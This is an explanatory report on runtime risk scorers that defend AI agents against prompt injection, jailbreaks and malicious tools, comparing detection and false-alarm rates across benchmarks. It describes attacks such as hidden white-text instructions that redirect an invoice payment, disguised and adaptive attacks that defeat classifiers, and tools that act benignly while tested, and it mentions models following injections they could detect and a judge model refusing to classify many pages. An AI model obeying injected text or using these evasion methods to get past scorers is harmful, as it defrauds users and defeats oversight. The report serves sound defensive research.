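# Runtime risk scoring of prompts and tool calls in AI agents: what it detects and how adaptive attackers defeat it

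## What a runtime risk score is and where it sits in an agent

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a command line. Much of the text it reads comes from strangers, and some of its actions, such as sending a payment or a message, are hard to undo. Many developers therefore add a component that assigns a number for risk to each incoming text, or to each action the model proposes, while the agent is running. This number is a runtime risk score. If it reaches a chosen limit, the system warns the user, asks for approval or blocks the step; otherwise the agent continues. The component has several names in the literature, including detector, guard model and classifier. This report uses "scorer" for all of them.

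Runtime scoring happens while the agent is working, unlike safety training, which changes the model itself, and testing, which finishes before release. A scorer can range from a list of suspicious phrases to a second language model. Its position in the agent's cycle of reading and acting heavily affects what it can catch.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way. Software around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run one operation with named arguments. The software runs the operation, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model answers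 without a tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

The model only writes requests, and ordinary software carries them out, so other code can intervene before that software runs them. Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on the company's Claude models, describes "hooks", which are functions that can inspect, alter or reject a tool call before it runs. If a hook rejects a call, the session continues. The model receives a notice of the rejection in place of the tool's result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed.

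### Why a model can take data for instructions

Every prompt mixes text with different levels of authority. Bolin explains that each item in a Codex prompt has a role indicating how much weight it should have, with system messages ranked first, then developer messages, then user messages. The model should treat tool results as information, never as instructions. But a model has to learn to follow these roles, and its architecture doesn't enforce them.

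In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the weakness to how language models work. They predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, without handling data and instructions separately. Databases have long had a related flaw, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can cure it with parameterised queries, which make the database engine treat the user's input as a value whatever it contains. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, likens the two flaws in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning because in both an attacker sends instructions through a channel meant for data. David C considers the comparison dangerous because it encourages developers to expect an equally complete cure for prompt injection, and there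 may never be one.

Experiments on the models' internals support the same conclusion. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that a conventional model starts from the same numerical representation of a word whether the word belongs to an instruction or a document, and has to infer the difference from context. They altered several open models so that every word of data gets a rotated version of its usual representation, then trained them on ordinary instruction-following examples. On average across models, the success rate of injected instructions fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test set and from 45% to 36% on another. Part of the weakness therefore lies in the architecture, but models with a built-in marker for data still followed many of the injected instructions.

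Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured the confusion directly with probes, which are small classifiers that work on a model's internal activations. They trained the probes on identical passages wrapped in different role labels, so the probes could learn only the effect of the label. On real conversations, the probes still responded to style, and classified text that sounded like the user as the user's even when it was inside a tool result. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded in 2% of cases where the measured confusion was lowest and in 70% where it was highest. Whether a model treats text as an instruction or as data is therefore a matter of degree, and an outsider can influence it by choosing the text's style.

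### Jailbreaks, direct injection and indirect injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. In a direct injection, the attacker is the person typing, such as a customer who gets a shop's chatbot to drop the shop's refund rules. An indirect injection sits in content that the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool result. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV so that the recruiter's system will approve it. NIST notes that a third party mounts this kind of attack, and the user is often the one harmed.

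A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user gets a model to break its own rules, such as by producing material it was trained to refuse. The programmer Willison (2024) complained of constantly seeing people write "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The categories overlap, since NIST counts both jailbreaks and direct prompt injections as "direct prompting attacks", and an indirect injection can contain a jailbreak. Anyone choosing a scorer still needs the distinction, because jailbreaks usually aim at forbidden content, which tends to leave traces in the wording. An injected passage that swaps one bank account for another contains nothing forbidden, and the harm comes from who wrote it and what the agent is about to do.

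### An invoice with two account numbers

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to pay the invoice for 1,840 euros that a printing company emailed this morning. The agent searches the mailbox and opens the email, which an attacker has tampered with. On screen it shows a normal invoice with the printer's account number, but it also contains white text on a white background that gives a different account and presents it as the one to use. The model receives the visible and hidden text as one run of text and proposes a payment call with the correct amount, the correct reference and the attacker's account as the recipient. The payment goes through, and the agent reports that it has paid the invoice.

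Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone without privileges tricks it into using its privileges on their behalf. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies. The agent here can move money, which the author of the hidden text has no privilege to do.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a case very close to this one. In its simulated office and bank, a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while injected text instructs the agent to send money to the attacker. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks that make an agent use a tool nobody asked for from "parameter injection", where the tool is legitimate but the attacker supplies an argument, as in the invoice example.

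They also sort users' requests by how much each leaves open. A fully specified request names the action and every detail, a "param-open" request names the action but leaves details to the content, and an "action-open" request tells the agent to do whatever the content calls for. Attacks succeeded far more often on action-open requests than on the other two kinds. The invoice request is param-open, so it is not the attacker's easiest target, but it is still awkward to defend because the correct account number also comes from the email. A rule that kept everything in emails out of payment calls would block legitimate payments as well as fraudulent ones.

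### Three places to take a score

Some defences don't produce a score. Prompt-level methods, in Ma and colleagues' grouping, rearrange or mark the prompt to help the model tell data from instructions. A system that does use a scorer can apply it to an incoming email, a proposed payment, or the session so far.

A scorer on incoming text receives the email before the model does, so blocking the email here stops the attack at the earliest point. The scorer processes white letters like any others because it works on the characters, not their appearance. But it has no information about what the model will do with the passage, and in many designs it has none about what the user asked for. It also can't determine from the text alone which account is the printer's. Honest invoices also tell the reader to pay a given account, so wording that resembles an instruction is weak evidence of an attack.

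At the payment call, the scorer works from the tool's name and arguments. The attacker's phrasing matters much less at this stage, because the call has to name the attacker's account however the hidden passage was worded. The scorer can compare that account with a list of known suppliers, or the amount with earlier payments. But the call is well formed and fits the request, and on its own it looks the same as a legitimate first payment to a new supplier. The two cases differ in where the account number came from, which the call does not record. As Ma and colleagues observe, defences that constrain an agent's actions need not recognise the injection, but they need a clean specification of what the agent is supposed to do. The request "Pay the invoice" does not specify which account to pay.

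A scorer that covers the whole session receives the request, the email and the proposed payment in order, so it can trace the account number in the call back to the hidden passage. It can also detect an attack spread over several steps, none of them alarming by itself. However, the score has to be ready before the harmful step, which in the invoice case comes almost at once, when little evidence has accumulated.

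Long sessions can also outgrow the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in, and the software then replaces older history with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this, so a scorer that works from the summary may lack the user's exact request. The record also includes the attacker's text, which could manipulate the scorer if it is itself a language model. Debenedetti and colleagues declined to use a language model as the judge in their tests because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge as well.

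### Counting a scorer's errors

Suppose a company tests a scorer on 1,000 emails, of which 100 contain an attack. The scorer gives each email a number between 0 and 1, and the system blocks every email that scores at or above a threshold of 0.7. The counts below are invented.

| | Blocked (0.7 or more) | Let through (below 0.7) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack emails | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless emails | 18 | 882 | 900 |

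The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the scorer flags, here 18 out of 900, or 2%. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of attacks that it lets through, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. Moving the threshold lowers one rate but raises the other. At 0.9, the system would typically block fewer harmless invoices and miss more attacks.

Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare scorers without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless emails score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in five of the six attack-email pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

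A scorer can have a high AUROC and still miss some attacks at every usable threshold. If it ranks 95 of the 100 attacks above every harmless email and the other five below every one, its AUROC is 0.95, but no threshold catches those five without also blocking every harmless email. An attacker who learns to write emails like those five gets past the scorer every time. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration, which is whether a score of 0.2 means a 20% chance of an attack.

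### Getting past the scorer and getting the money

An attack that passes the scorer can still fail. Suppose the model ignored the hidden text in 12 of the 20 attack emails that got through in the table. In the other eight, it proposed a payment to the attacker, but the bank refused three of the transfers because the model had copied the account number wrongly. The attacker received money five times. The attack success rate, the share of all attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal, is therefore 5%, compared with a miss rate of 20%.

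Debenedetti and colleagues define their main measure this way, and in 2024 they found that weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to follow the injected instructions. Their environment checks the outcome after the run. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes its check functions, which verify, for example, whether an email was sent or funds were moved. The opposite mismatch occurs when a scorer flags an attack that succeeds anyway, because the system only logs the score or because the user clicks through the warning.

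A low attack success rate may therefore be due more to the model than to the scorer, and only a comparison of the same agent with and without the scorer can separate their effects. It may also come with too great a loss of usefulness, since a scorer that blocks everything brings the rate to zero. For this reason, Debenedetti and colleagues also report the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences and found that most either made the agent considerably less useful or remained insecure.

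### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

All these figures depend on the attacks used to measure them. A static attack set is a fixed collection of attacks written without regard to the defence under test, whereas an adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence, using knowledge of its design or observations of how it reacts. Spam filters had the same problem. By 2004 spammers were padding their messages with innocent words to outweigh the ones that filters penalised, so a filter's results on old spam poorly predicted its results on new spam.

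Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than static ones. Ma and colleagues tested PIGuard, a classifier designed to detect injections, on an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Static attacks succeeded 0% of the time and adaptive attacks 28.0%, even though the simulated attacker learned only which attempts had succeeded. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, reports that *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study of 12 defences, found a larger increase for the same classifier, from 0% against static attacks to 71% against automated attackers that could put considerable effort into repeated attempts.

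## Scoring the text an agent reads

Four kinds of text scorer are common: lists of patterns, small classifiers trained on labelled attacks, language models that answer a question about the text, and probes on the agent's internal activations. Each responds to different features of the text, so they miss different attacks and block different harmless passages.

### How each kind produces its number

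A pattern scorer searches text for wording that attackers often use, which a developer has described in regular expressions, templates that each match many variations of a phrase. A typical pattern matches commands to disregard earlier instructions. In the simplest design, a single match marks the text as an attack, so the score is either 0 or 1. Other tools give each pattern a severity and combine the matches, for instance by taking the highest, so a text with matches of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.9. A text that matches no pattern scores 0, even if it is an attack.

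A fine-tuned encoder learns its own cues from examples. An encoder is a language model that turns a text into a numerical representation instead of continuing it. Many injection scorers start from DeBERTa, an encoder from Microsoft. The software splits the text into tokens, and the encoder converts them into vectors, adjusting each one based on the others. A final layer then produces two numbers called logits, b for "benign" and m for "malicious". The softmax function turns them into a probability of attack, e^m / (e^m + e^b). With b = -1 and m = 2, the score is about 0.95. In the examples on Meta's documentation page *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a widely used scorer of this kind gives a short greeting 0.001 and a prompt that combines an override command with a dangerous request 1.000.

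A language model can also act as a judge. It is given the text and a question, such as whether the text contains instructions aimed at an AI system, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the sum of the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.36 and "no" has 0.04, the score is 0.90. The model can instead write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, but this takes longer and often produces only a yes or a no.

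Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested a newer variant called typed decision models, which generate no text and return probabilities for a fixed set of answers in a single pass. The first was Jev, from the company TypeSafe AI. These models were more accurate than a single-pass query to the general models underlying them. Judges that reason at length sometimes ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict, and the attack then went through. Delaunay also found that the "confidence" value returned with each typed decision is a fixed rescaling of the highest probability, so it adds no information about how far to trust the answer.

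A linear probe scores text using activations, which are numbers the agent's model already computes as it processes the text. When the model processes an email, each layer represents each token as a long list of activations, h. Researchers record these lists for many attacks and harmless texts, then fit a list of weights w and a constant c that separate the two groups. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds the results and the constant, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1 with the function 1 / (1 + e^-(w·h + c)). A total of 1.5 gives a score of about 0.82. Ye and colleagues used the same technique to measure which source a model attributes a passage to.

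A probe adds very little computation, but the developer needs access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models normally lack. The probe can score the text only after the model has processed it, so the system must hold back any tool call until the probe has finished.

Companies also sell text scoring through hosted services, such as Google's Model Armor and Microsoft's Prompt Shields. The customer sends the text and receives a verdict but has no access to the scorer.

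### Length, delay and cost

Encoders usually have short input windows. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 accepts 512 tokens, or roughly 400 English words, and many emails and most web pages are longer. ProtectAI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, which describes a popular 2024 encoder, includes sample code that cuts the text off at 512 tokens and leaves the rest unscored. Meta advises developers to split long texts into segments and scan them in parallel.

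Splitting a document into segments closes the gap but raises the number of false alarms, because one flagged segment is enough to flag the whole document. If a scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments and its errors are independent, it will flag a harmless 20-segment document with probability 1 - 0.99^20, or about 18%. The true figure is usually lower because segments of one document resemble each other, but a false-positive rate measured on short prompts is still a poor estimate of the rate on long pages.

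Judges accept much longer texts, but they still have a limit. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that almost 12% of the web pages in its test exceeded Jev's limit when supplied as HTML. A system needs a rule for such pages, because if it lets them through unscored, an attacker can avoid the scorer by making a page long.

On one A100 graphics processor, Prompt Guard 2 takes 92.4 milliseconds to scan 512 tokens. A smaller version with 22 million parameters, about a quarter as many, takes 19.3 milliseconds. Larger guard models, language models trained for safety judgements, can be just as quick on suitable hardware. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports median times of 20.5 milliseconds for Llama Guard 3 with 1 billion parameters and 86 milliseconds for Llama Guard 4 with 12 billion. An agent that reads dozens of documents for one request incurs this delay for each one, unless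 it scans them in parallel.

Prices differ far more than speeds. The hosting company Groq lists a price of $0.04 per million tokens on its page *Prompt Guard 2 86M*, or about two cents for a thousand inputs that fill the model's context window. Chen and colleagues paid between $18.95 and $180.61 per thousand web pages to use frontier models as judges, and about $0.18 to run their own small scorer on a rented processor.

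### Detection on fixed attack sets

Pattern rules do well on attacks with distinctive wording. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the rules of prompt-shield, an open-source scorer, on 8,276 attacks from three published collections that were not used to design the rules. The rules caught 63% of the attacks overall, including about 92% of those that openly override earlier instructions and about 99% of attempts to extract data, which tend to contain web addresses or account identifiers. They caught an average of about 37% of subtler indirect injections, where the planted instruction reads like an ordinary request. On a separate collection with many paraphrased attacks, they caught one attack in 60.

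Prompt Guard 2's results also vary greatly from one dataset to another. Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, reports that the model detected 97.5% of attacks in a private set of English jailbreaks, at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts. The first Prompt Guard detected 21.2% at the same false-positive rate, even though its AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.998 for Prompt Guard 2. Meta attributes the gain to a training penalty that discourages overconfident predictions on harmless prompts.

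Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard* reports a similar detection rate, 97.3%, on prompts from Gandalf, a game in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. But it reports an F1 of only 0.24 on the collection of mostly paraphrased attacks that defeated Munirathinam's rules. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate (the share of attacks that the scorer flags) and precision (the share of flagged items that are attacks), so it is high only when both are high.

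Meta's definition of an attack explains part of this spread. Prompt Guard 2 labels a text malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. Its predecessor had a separate "injection" label for any text that might cause a model to follow unintended instructions, but Meta dropped that label after finding the objective "too broad to be useful". The hidden passage in the invoice example only gives an account number and doesn't try to override any instructions, so it falls largely outside what the scorer is meant to detect.

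A guard model's size is a poor predictor of how well it detects attacks. On an English prompt-injection set, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports that Llama Guard 3, with 1 billion parameters, caught 68% of attacks, while Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion, caught 66%. YuFeng-XGuard-Reason, with 8 billion, caught 90%. The Llama Guard models were trained to recognise harmful content, which a prompt injection need not contain.

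*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 scorers from 17 developers, including general-purpose models acting as judges. On prompt injection, the two best specialised scorers outperformed the general-purpose models. On jailbreaks, general-purpose models had a higher median detection rate than specialised scorers on three of four datasets and a lower median false-positive rate. However, they were slower, and closed frontier models cost ten to a hundred times as much. A developer who needs protection from both attacks may therefore need two scorers. *BELLS-O* left out attacks optimised against a particular model, so its ranking applies to standard techniques.

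### PIDS-Bench

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, examined how scorers behave on text unlike their training data. Their main collection has 35,000 prompts, which they divided into parts for training, choosing thresholds and ordinary testing. They then added stress sets:

- 1,472 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and similar subjects
- 405 attacks disguised with look-alike letters, digits in place of letters or invisible characters
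- 2,000 prompts, half of them attacks, from medicine, law, finance and programming
- 1,998 prompts, half of them attacks, in unfamiliar formats: wrapped in JSON (a common format for tool results), surrounded by padding or preceded by an official-looking prefix

Shire and Kim trained three scorers: a logistic regression on weighted word counts and two encoders based on DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They also tested four existing scorers without retraining them. The table gives results at a threshold of 0.5, except where they used only the scorer's own verdict.

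| Scorer | F1, ordinary test | Disguised attacks detected | F1, new subjects | Harmless security prompts flagged | Harmless prompts in new formats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.97 | 97% | 0.95 | 41% | 79% |
| DistilBERT | 0.98 | 99% | 0.89 | 47% | 78% |
| DeBERTa | 0.99 | 99% | 0.96 | 38% | 81% |
| ProtectAI's encoder | 0.90 | 91% | 0.91 | 22% | 45% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.80 | 97% | 0.80 | 80% | 100% |
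| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.54 | 32% | 0.19 | 15% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.57 | 48% | 0.79 | 18% | 22% |

The scorers in the top three rows have an advantage because they were trained on data from the same sources as the ordinary test. Their training also included the same kinds of disguise, so their near-perfect detection of disguised attacks shows only that they can detect familiar kinds. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37% of ordinary attacks, far below Meta's own figure, but only 29% of the attacks in the collection are direct overrides, the type it targets. Shire and Kim also used only its verdicts, although Meta's sample code prints a score, and a lower threshold might have caught more.

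New subjects caused one scorer to miss many attacks and another to flag harmless text. DistilBERT detected 99% or more of the attacks in medicine, law and finance but only 44% of those in programming text. The word-count scorer caught 92% of attacks in programming text but flagged a quarter of harmless legal passages. A combined score for new subjects would not show which of these problems a scorer has.

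Format had the largest effect on harmless text. DeBERTa flagged 38% of the harmless security prompts unaltered. In a sample of these prompts, it flagged 72% when Shire and Kim wrapped them in JSON and 92% when they added an official-looking prefix. Agents often receive tool results as JSON, so a scorer that works well on typed prompts may raise many more false alarms on tool results.

### Why scorers block harmless text

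Over-blocking happens when a scorer flags harmless text because it resembles an attack. The cause is easiest to see in the word-count scorer, where every word has a visible weight. "Disregard", "system" and "hidden" push the score strongly towards attack, and so do everyday technical words such as "tool" and "internal". A harmless request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking scored 0.85. Words that refer to systems, tools or context appeared in 39% of the harmless security prompts that Shire and Kim took from public collections.

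Rules also flag harmless text. A simple pattern list that Shire and Kim used as a baseline caught only 3.5% of ordinary attacks but flagged 23% of the harmless security prompts. Munirathinam's rules flagged under 1% of the prompts in NotInject, a collection of harmless text with attack-like vocabulary, but 32% of the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark of requests to agents. Administrative requests in AgentHarm combined verbs and nouns that the rules treat as signs of an attack.

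Raising the threshold would help little because many of these texts score near the top. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32% of the harmless security prompts a score of at least 0.9 and 63% a score of at most 0.1, with few in between. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for the three scorers they had trained, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of the harmless security prompts from public collections. The best average flag rate they reached was 23%.

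Shire and Kim also retrained the encoders with 419 extra harmless examples full of security language. DeBERTa's false-positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on harmless prompts they had written for the benchmark, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on harmless prompts from public collections. DeBERTa had apparently learned to recognise the style of the extra examples, and a developer who tested only on similar examples would have concluded that the problem was solved. Shire and Kim did not try adding examples from the public collections, which might work better.

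These rates come from prompts chosen to be difficult, and the same DeBERTa scorer flagged only about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. Over-blocking therefore matters more for a security team's assistant, which would read text like the difficult prompts every day, than for an assistant that books restaurants, which would rarely see it.

### Injections in web pages

Most of the attacks in these tests are short prompts, but Chen and colleagues, who include researchers at the AI search company Perplexity, built BrowseSafe++ from whole web pages. It contains 38,675 attacked pages, each paired with a clean copy that is identical except for the injection. If the clean pages were unrelated, a scorer might succeed by recognising topics or layouts common among the attacked pages. The researchers found 32,187 of the injections on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026.

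Browser agents receive pages in different forms, so Chen and colleagues supply each page in four views: HTML source code, Markdown (a simplified text version), the accessibility tree (the outline that browsers produce for screen readers), and a screenshot. They checked that the injection was present in every view, which lets them compare how well scorers recognise the same attack. On a live website, converting a page from one view to another can also remove or alter an injection.

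For each text view, they report F1, accuracy and the false-positive rate, but not the detection rate. Half of the 18,350 test pages contain an attack, so for scorers that judged every page, the detection rate is twice the accuracy, minus 1, plus the false-positive rate. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on HTML, that gives 2 × 0.911 - 1 + 0.143, or about 97%. Each cell below gives the share of attacked pages detected, calculated this way, followed by the share of clean pages flagged.

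| Scorer | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% / 1% | 94% / 7% | 92% / 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% / 14% | 97% / 15% | 96% / 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% / 21% | 97% / 21% | 97% / 19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% / 67% | 94% / 69% | 98% / 71% |

The general-purpose models other than Claude Opus 5.5 caught nearly all the attacks but raised many false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged about two-thirds of clean pages, which would make a browser agent nearly useless. Opus 5.5, Anthropic's larger model, flagged only 4% to 5% of clean pages but missed between a fifth and a quarter of the attacks on the pages it judged.

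Chen and colleagues trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a scorer with 0.8 billion parameters, on other pairs from the same collection. It scores a page in overlapping windows of 512 tokens and uses the highest window score for the whole page. Training penalizes wrong answers as usual, but also penalizes the scorer when an attacked page doesn't score higher than its clean copy by a set margin. This discourages the scorer from relying on anything the two pages share, including legitimate instructions such as button labels. At a stricter threshold, it flagged under 1% of clean Markdown pages, but its detection rate on Markdown pages, calculated from the reported F1, fell from 94% to about 84%.

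All these detection rates are probably higher than they would be for attacks in general. A page from a live website was considered for the test only if Perplexity's existing classifier or a set of text patterns flagged it. Three language models, including GPT-5.5, then voted twice each, and the page was kept only if at least four of the six votes found an injection. Attacks that such scorers tend to miss therefore had little chance of entering the test. BrowseSafe-Guard also benefited from training on similar pages.

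Some models declined to give a verdict. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 42% of attacked HTML pages and 18% of clean ones. It wrongly flagged 6.5% of the clean pages it classified, but its false-positive rate rises to 23.6% if refusals count as flags. Developers who use a language model as a judge have to choose how to handle refusals, and that choice can change the false-positive rate more than switching models would.

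The view also affects which attacks a scorer finds. In Markdown, detection of explicit commands to ignore earlier instructions fell by about 4 percentage points, while detection of several less direct types, including attempts to change the agent's role, fell by 14 to 16 points. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B caught 74% of attacks in its best single view, but 88% when Chen and colleagues counted an attack as detected if the model flagged it in any of the three text views. Combining views also combines their false alarms. GPT-5.4 nano had an F1 of 0.78 on its best text view but only 0.38 on screenshots.

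Chen and colleagues also gave 15 of the models the same attacked pages while they worked on a user's task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that page when asked only to classify it. A model that can detect an attack may still follow it during a task, which is a reason to run the scorer as a separate step. These injections were fixed, and the section on adaptive attackers describes what happened when Chen and colleagues revised them in response to each agent's behaviour.

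### The same instruction in two tasks

Better training can reduce many of these errors, but some come from missing information. Suppose a software project's description tells the reader to download and run an installation script. If the user asked the agent to set up the project, running the script is part of the job. If the user only asked which licence the project has, the instruction is unrelated to the task, and following it could give an attacker control of the computer.

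A scorer that receives only the text must give a passage the same score whether its use is legitimate or hostile. If a passage is legitimate in 90 sessions and hostile in 10, the most accurate score possible is 0.1. A threshold at or below 0.1 blocks all 90 legitimate uses, and a higher one lets all 10 attacks through. A larger model or more training data can't improve on this, because nothing in the input distinguishes the two groups.

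Most of the tests above work under this restriction. Chen and colleagues withheld the user's task from the scorers, and Shire and Kim define a detector as a component that receives a single string. The difficulty is greatest for action-open requests, where the user wants the agent to follow the instructions in a document. A scorer that flags every instruction would block the task.

Giving the scorer the user's request along with the text would distinguish the two uses of the installation script, but it would not resolve the invoice case, where both account numbers fit the request and the only difference is who wrote them.

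## Scoring a tool call before it runs

In the invoice example, the payment call has to name the attacker's account no matter how the hidden text is worded. A scorer that checks the call can therefore stop an attack even if every text scorer rated the email harmless.

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) tested a scorer on 100 injections in five styles, including polite requests, false claims of authority and instructions buried in long documents. The scorer stopped all 100 resulting plans and allowed all 100 harmless counterparts. But the injections differed only in wording, and the scorer's rules already covered the one harmful call they all led to. The test therefore shows that wording doesn't affect the scorer, but not how well it handles unfamiliar actions.

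Attackers can also disguise the call itself, especially if it is a shell command, because the same operation can be written in many ways. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a checker that rewrites commands in plainer forms before comparing them with 170 rules. It correctly judged about 93% of disguised commands, but Yang had patched the rules beforehand and doesn't present this as a test on unseen cases.

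### NEXUS: rules and nine features of a plan

NEXUS scores a plan, a series of proposed tool calls, before any of them runs. Each call has labels for the permissions it needs, its estimated cost, whether it can be undone and whether it involves sensitive data. Someone who knows the tool has to supply these labels. NEXUS currently supports seven tools.

Nine rules check the plan for missing permissions, irreversible actions, access to sensitive data, network access, overspending, suspicious patterns, ambiguous scope, wildcards that could affect many files, and privileged operations driven by outside content. An argument inspector also looks for credentials, sensitive file paths and database fields, and suspicious web addresses. It relies on matching text, and in one test it flagged a harmless clean-up log because the path contained "/tmp/".

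The learned part is a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as the linear probe in the previous section. It gives a weight to each of nine features:

- the number of steps
- the number of file steps, of database steps and of network steps
- the number of different tool categories
- the total estimated cost
- whether any step is irreversible, whether any involves sensitive data, and whether any deletes something

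None of these features records who receives a payment, so two payments that differ only in the account number get the same learned score. NEXUS then calibrates the score and combines it with the rules to choose one of four responses, which later sections cover.

On 128 test plans, NEXUS flagged 97 of the 103 unsafe plans and one of the 25 safe ones. Hossain and colleagues report an F1 of 0.949, although these counts give 0.965. The reported F1 was the same for the rules alone, so the learned score did not improve detection and only changed which response NEXUS chose. The value of argument inspection is unclear because the results are inconsistent. The rules alone miss 16 of the 19 unsafe plans that access sensitive data in the results by category, but only six unsafe plans of any kind in the overall results.

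The split sizes don't add up either. Hossain and colleagues describe 428 plans, but the 300 for training, 63 for choosing thresholds and 128 for testing total 491. Their notes on the released data list only the 300 and the 128, so the 63 must overlap with one of these groups. The 63 probably belong to the test set, because the stated proportions are 70%, 15% and 15%, and the two smaller shares together come to 128 plans. The overlap would have had little effect on F1, which hardly changed with the thresholds. A more serious limitation is that 420 of the 428 plans come from templates, so the test plans closely resemble the training plans.

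F1 can also look high because most of the test items are unsafe. Flagging every plan in this test would give an F1 of 0.89. On a second set of 200 plans, written without the rules' vocabulary, NEXUS had an F1 of 0.881, while flagging everything would give 0.90. NEXUS stopped 16 of the 35 safe plans in that set. GPT-4o, judging the same plans, had an F1 of 0.956 but took about 1.2 seconds per plan, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for NEXUS.

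NEXUS's results on other researchers' data varied widely. On 564 records from R-Judge, a collection of agent sessions labelled safe or unsafe, it had an F1 of 0.861, compared with 0.849 for the rules alone. The gain came mainly from one extra rule about permanent access, not from the learned score.

On AgentHarm, with 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks, NEXUS had an F1 of only 0.591, below the 0.667 that flagging every task would give. The reported precision and recall imply that it flagged about 71% of the harmful tasks and 68% of the harmless ones. Many pairs of tasks use the same tools and differ only in the purpose stated in the request, which Hossain and colleagues did not include in the plans.

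### Trust No Tool: the history behind a call

*Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a different attack, in which the tool itself is malicious. The tool behaves normally while the agent tests it and does harm only when a later call meets a hidden condition. Yan, Li and colleagues built 1,970 episodes from tasks in five existing collections, pairing malicious versions with safe ones that look much the same. In each episode, the agent probes the tool three times before proposing the final call.

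The VISTA-Guard scorer converts the episode into a short structured text with two parts. The first part counts warning signs from the probes, such as a tool returning an object with the wrong identifier. The second part describes the final call, including the tool's name and the number of arguments that suggest high impact, a bypassed check or a safeguard.

A fine-tuned language model then computes how likely this text is to continue with the label "low_risk" and how likely with "high_risk". The logarithms of these two likelihoods are s_low and s_high, and the risk score is:

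r = exp(s_high) / (exp(s_low) + exp(s_high))

The calculation is the same as for the yes-or-no judge in the previous section, but here Yan and colleagues trained the model on labelled episodes. The system rejects the call if the score r reaches a threshold. They chose the threshold on the training data, penalising missed harmful calls more heavily than rejected harmless ones.

The best version, based on Mistral 7B, missed 4.2% of harmful calls and rejected 5.0% of harmless ones. It separated harmful from harmless calls perfectly in two of the five test groups but made many more errors in the worst one. Versions based on five other models missed between 4.6% and 9.6% of harmful calls and rejected between 10.6% and 40.4% of harmless ones. GPT-5.4, used as a judge without this training, missed 22.2% of harmful calls and rejected 80.4% of harmless ones.

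Yan and colleagues also trained one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on different parts of the evidence:

| Evidence given to the scorer | Harmful calls missed | Harmless calls rejected |
|---|---|---|
| History and final call, structured | 4.6% | 18.8% |
| Raw text of the episode | 9.2% | 20.7% |
| History only | 12.8% | 41.1% |
| Final call only | 4.5% | 89.0% |

When the scorer saw only the final call, it had to reject nearly nine in ten harmless calls to avoid missing harmful ones. A call's arguments can also be misleading. In one episode, a call to export a shared document included settings for strict review and safe mode, and a language model judge let it through. VISTA-Guard rejected it with a score of 0.562, after two of the probes returned inconsistent checksums (short codes that reveal whether data has changed).

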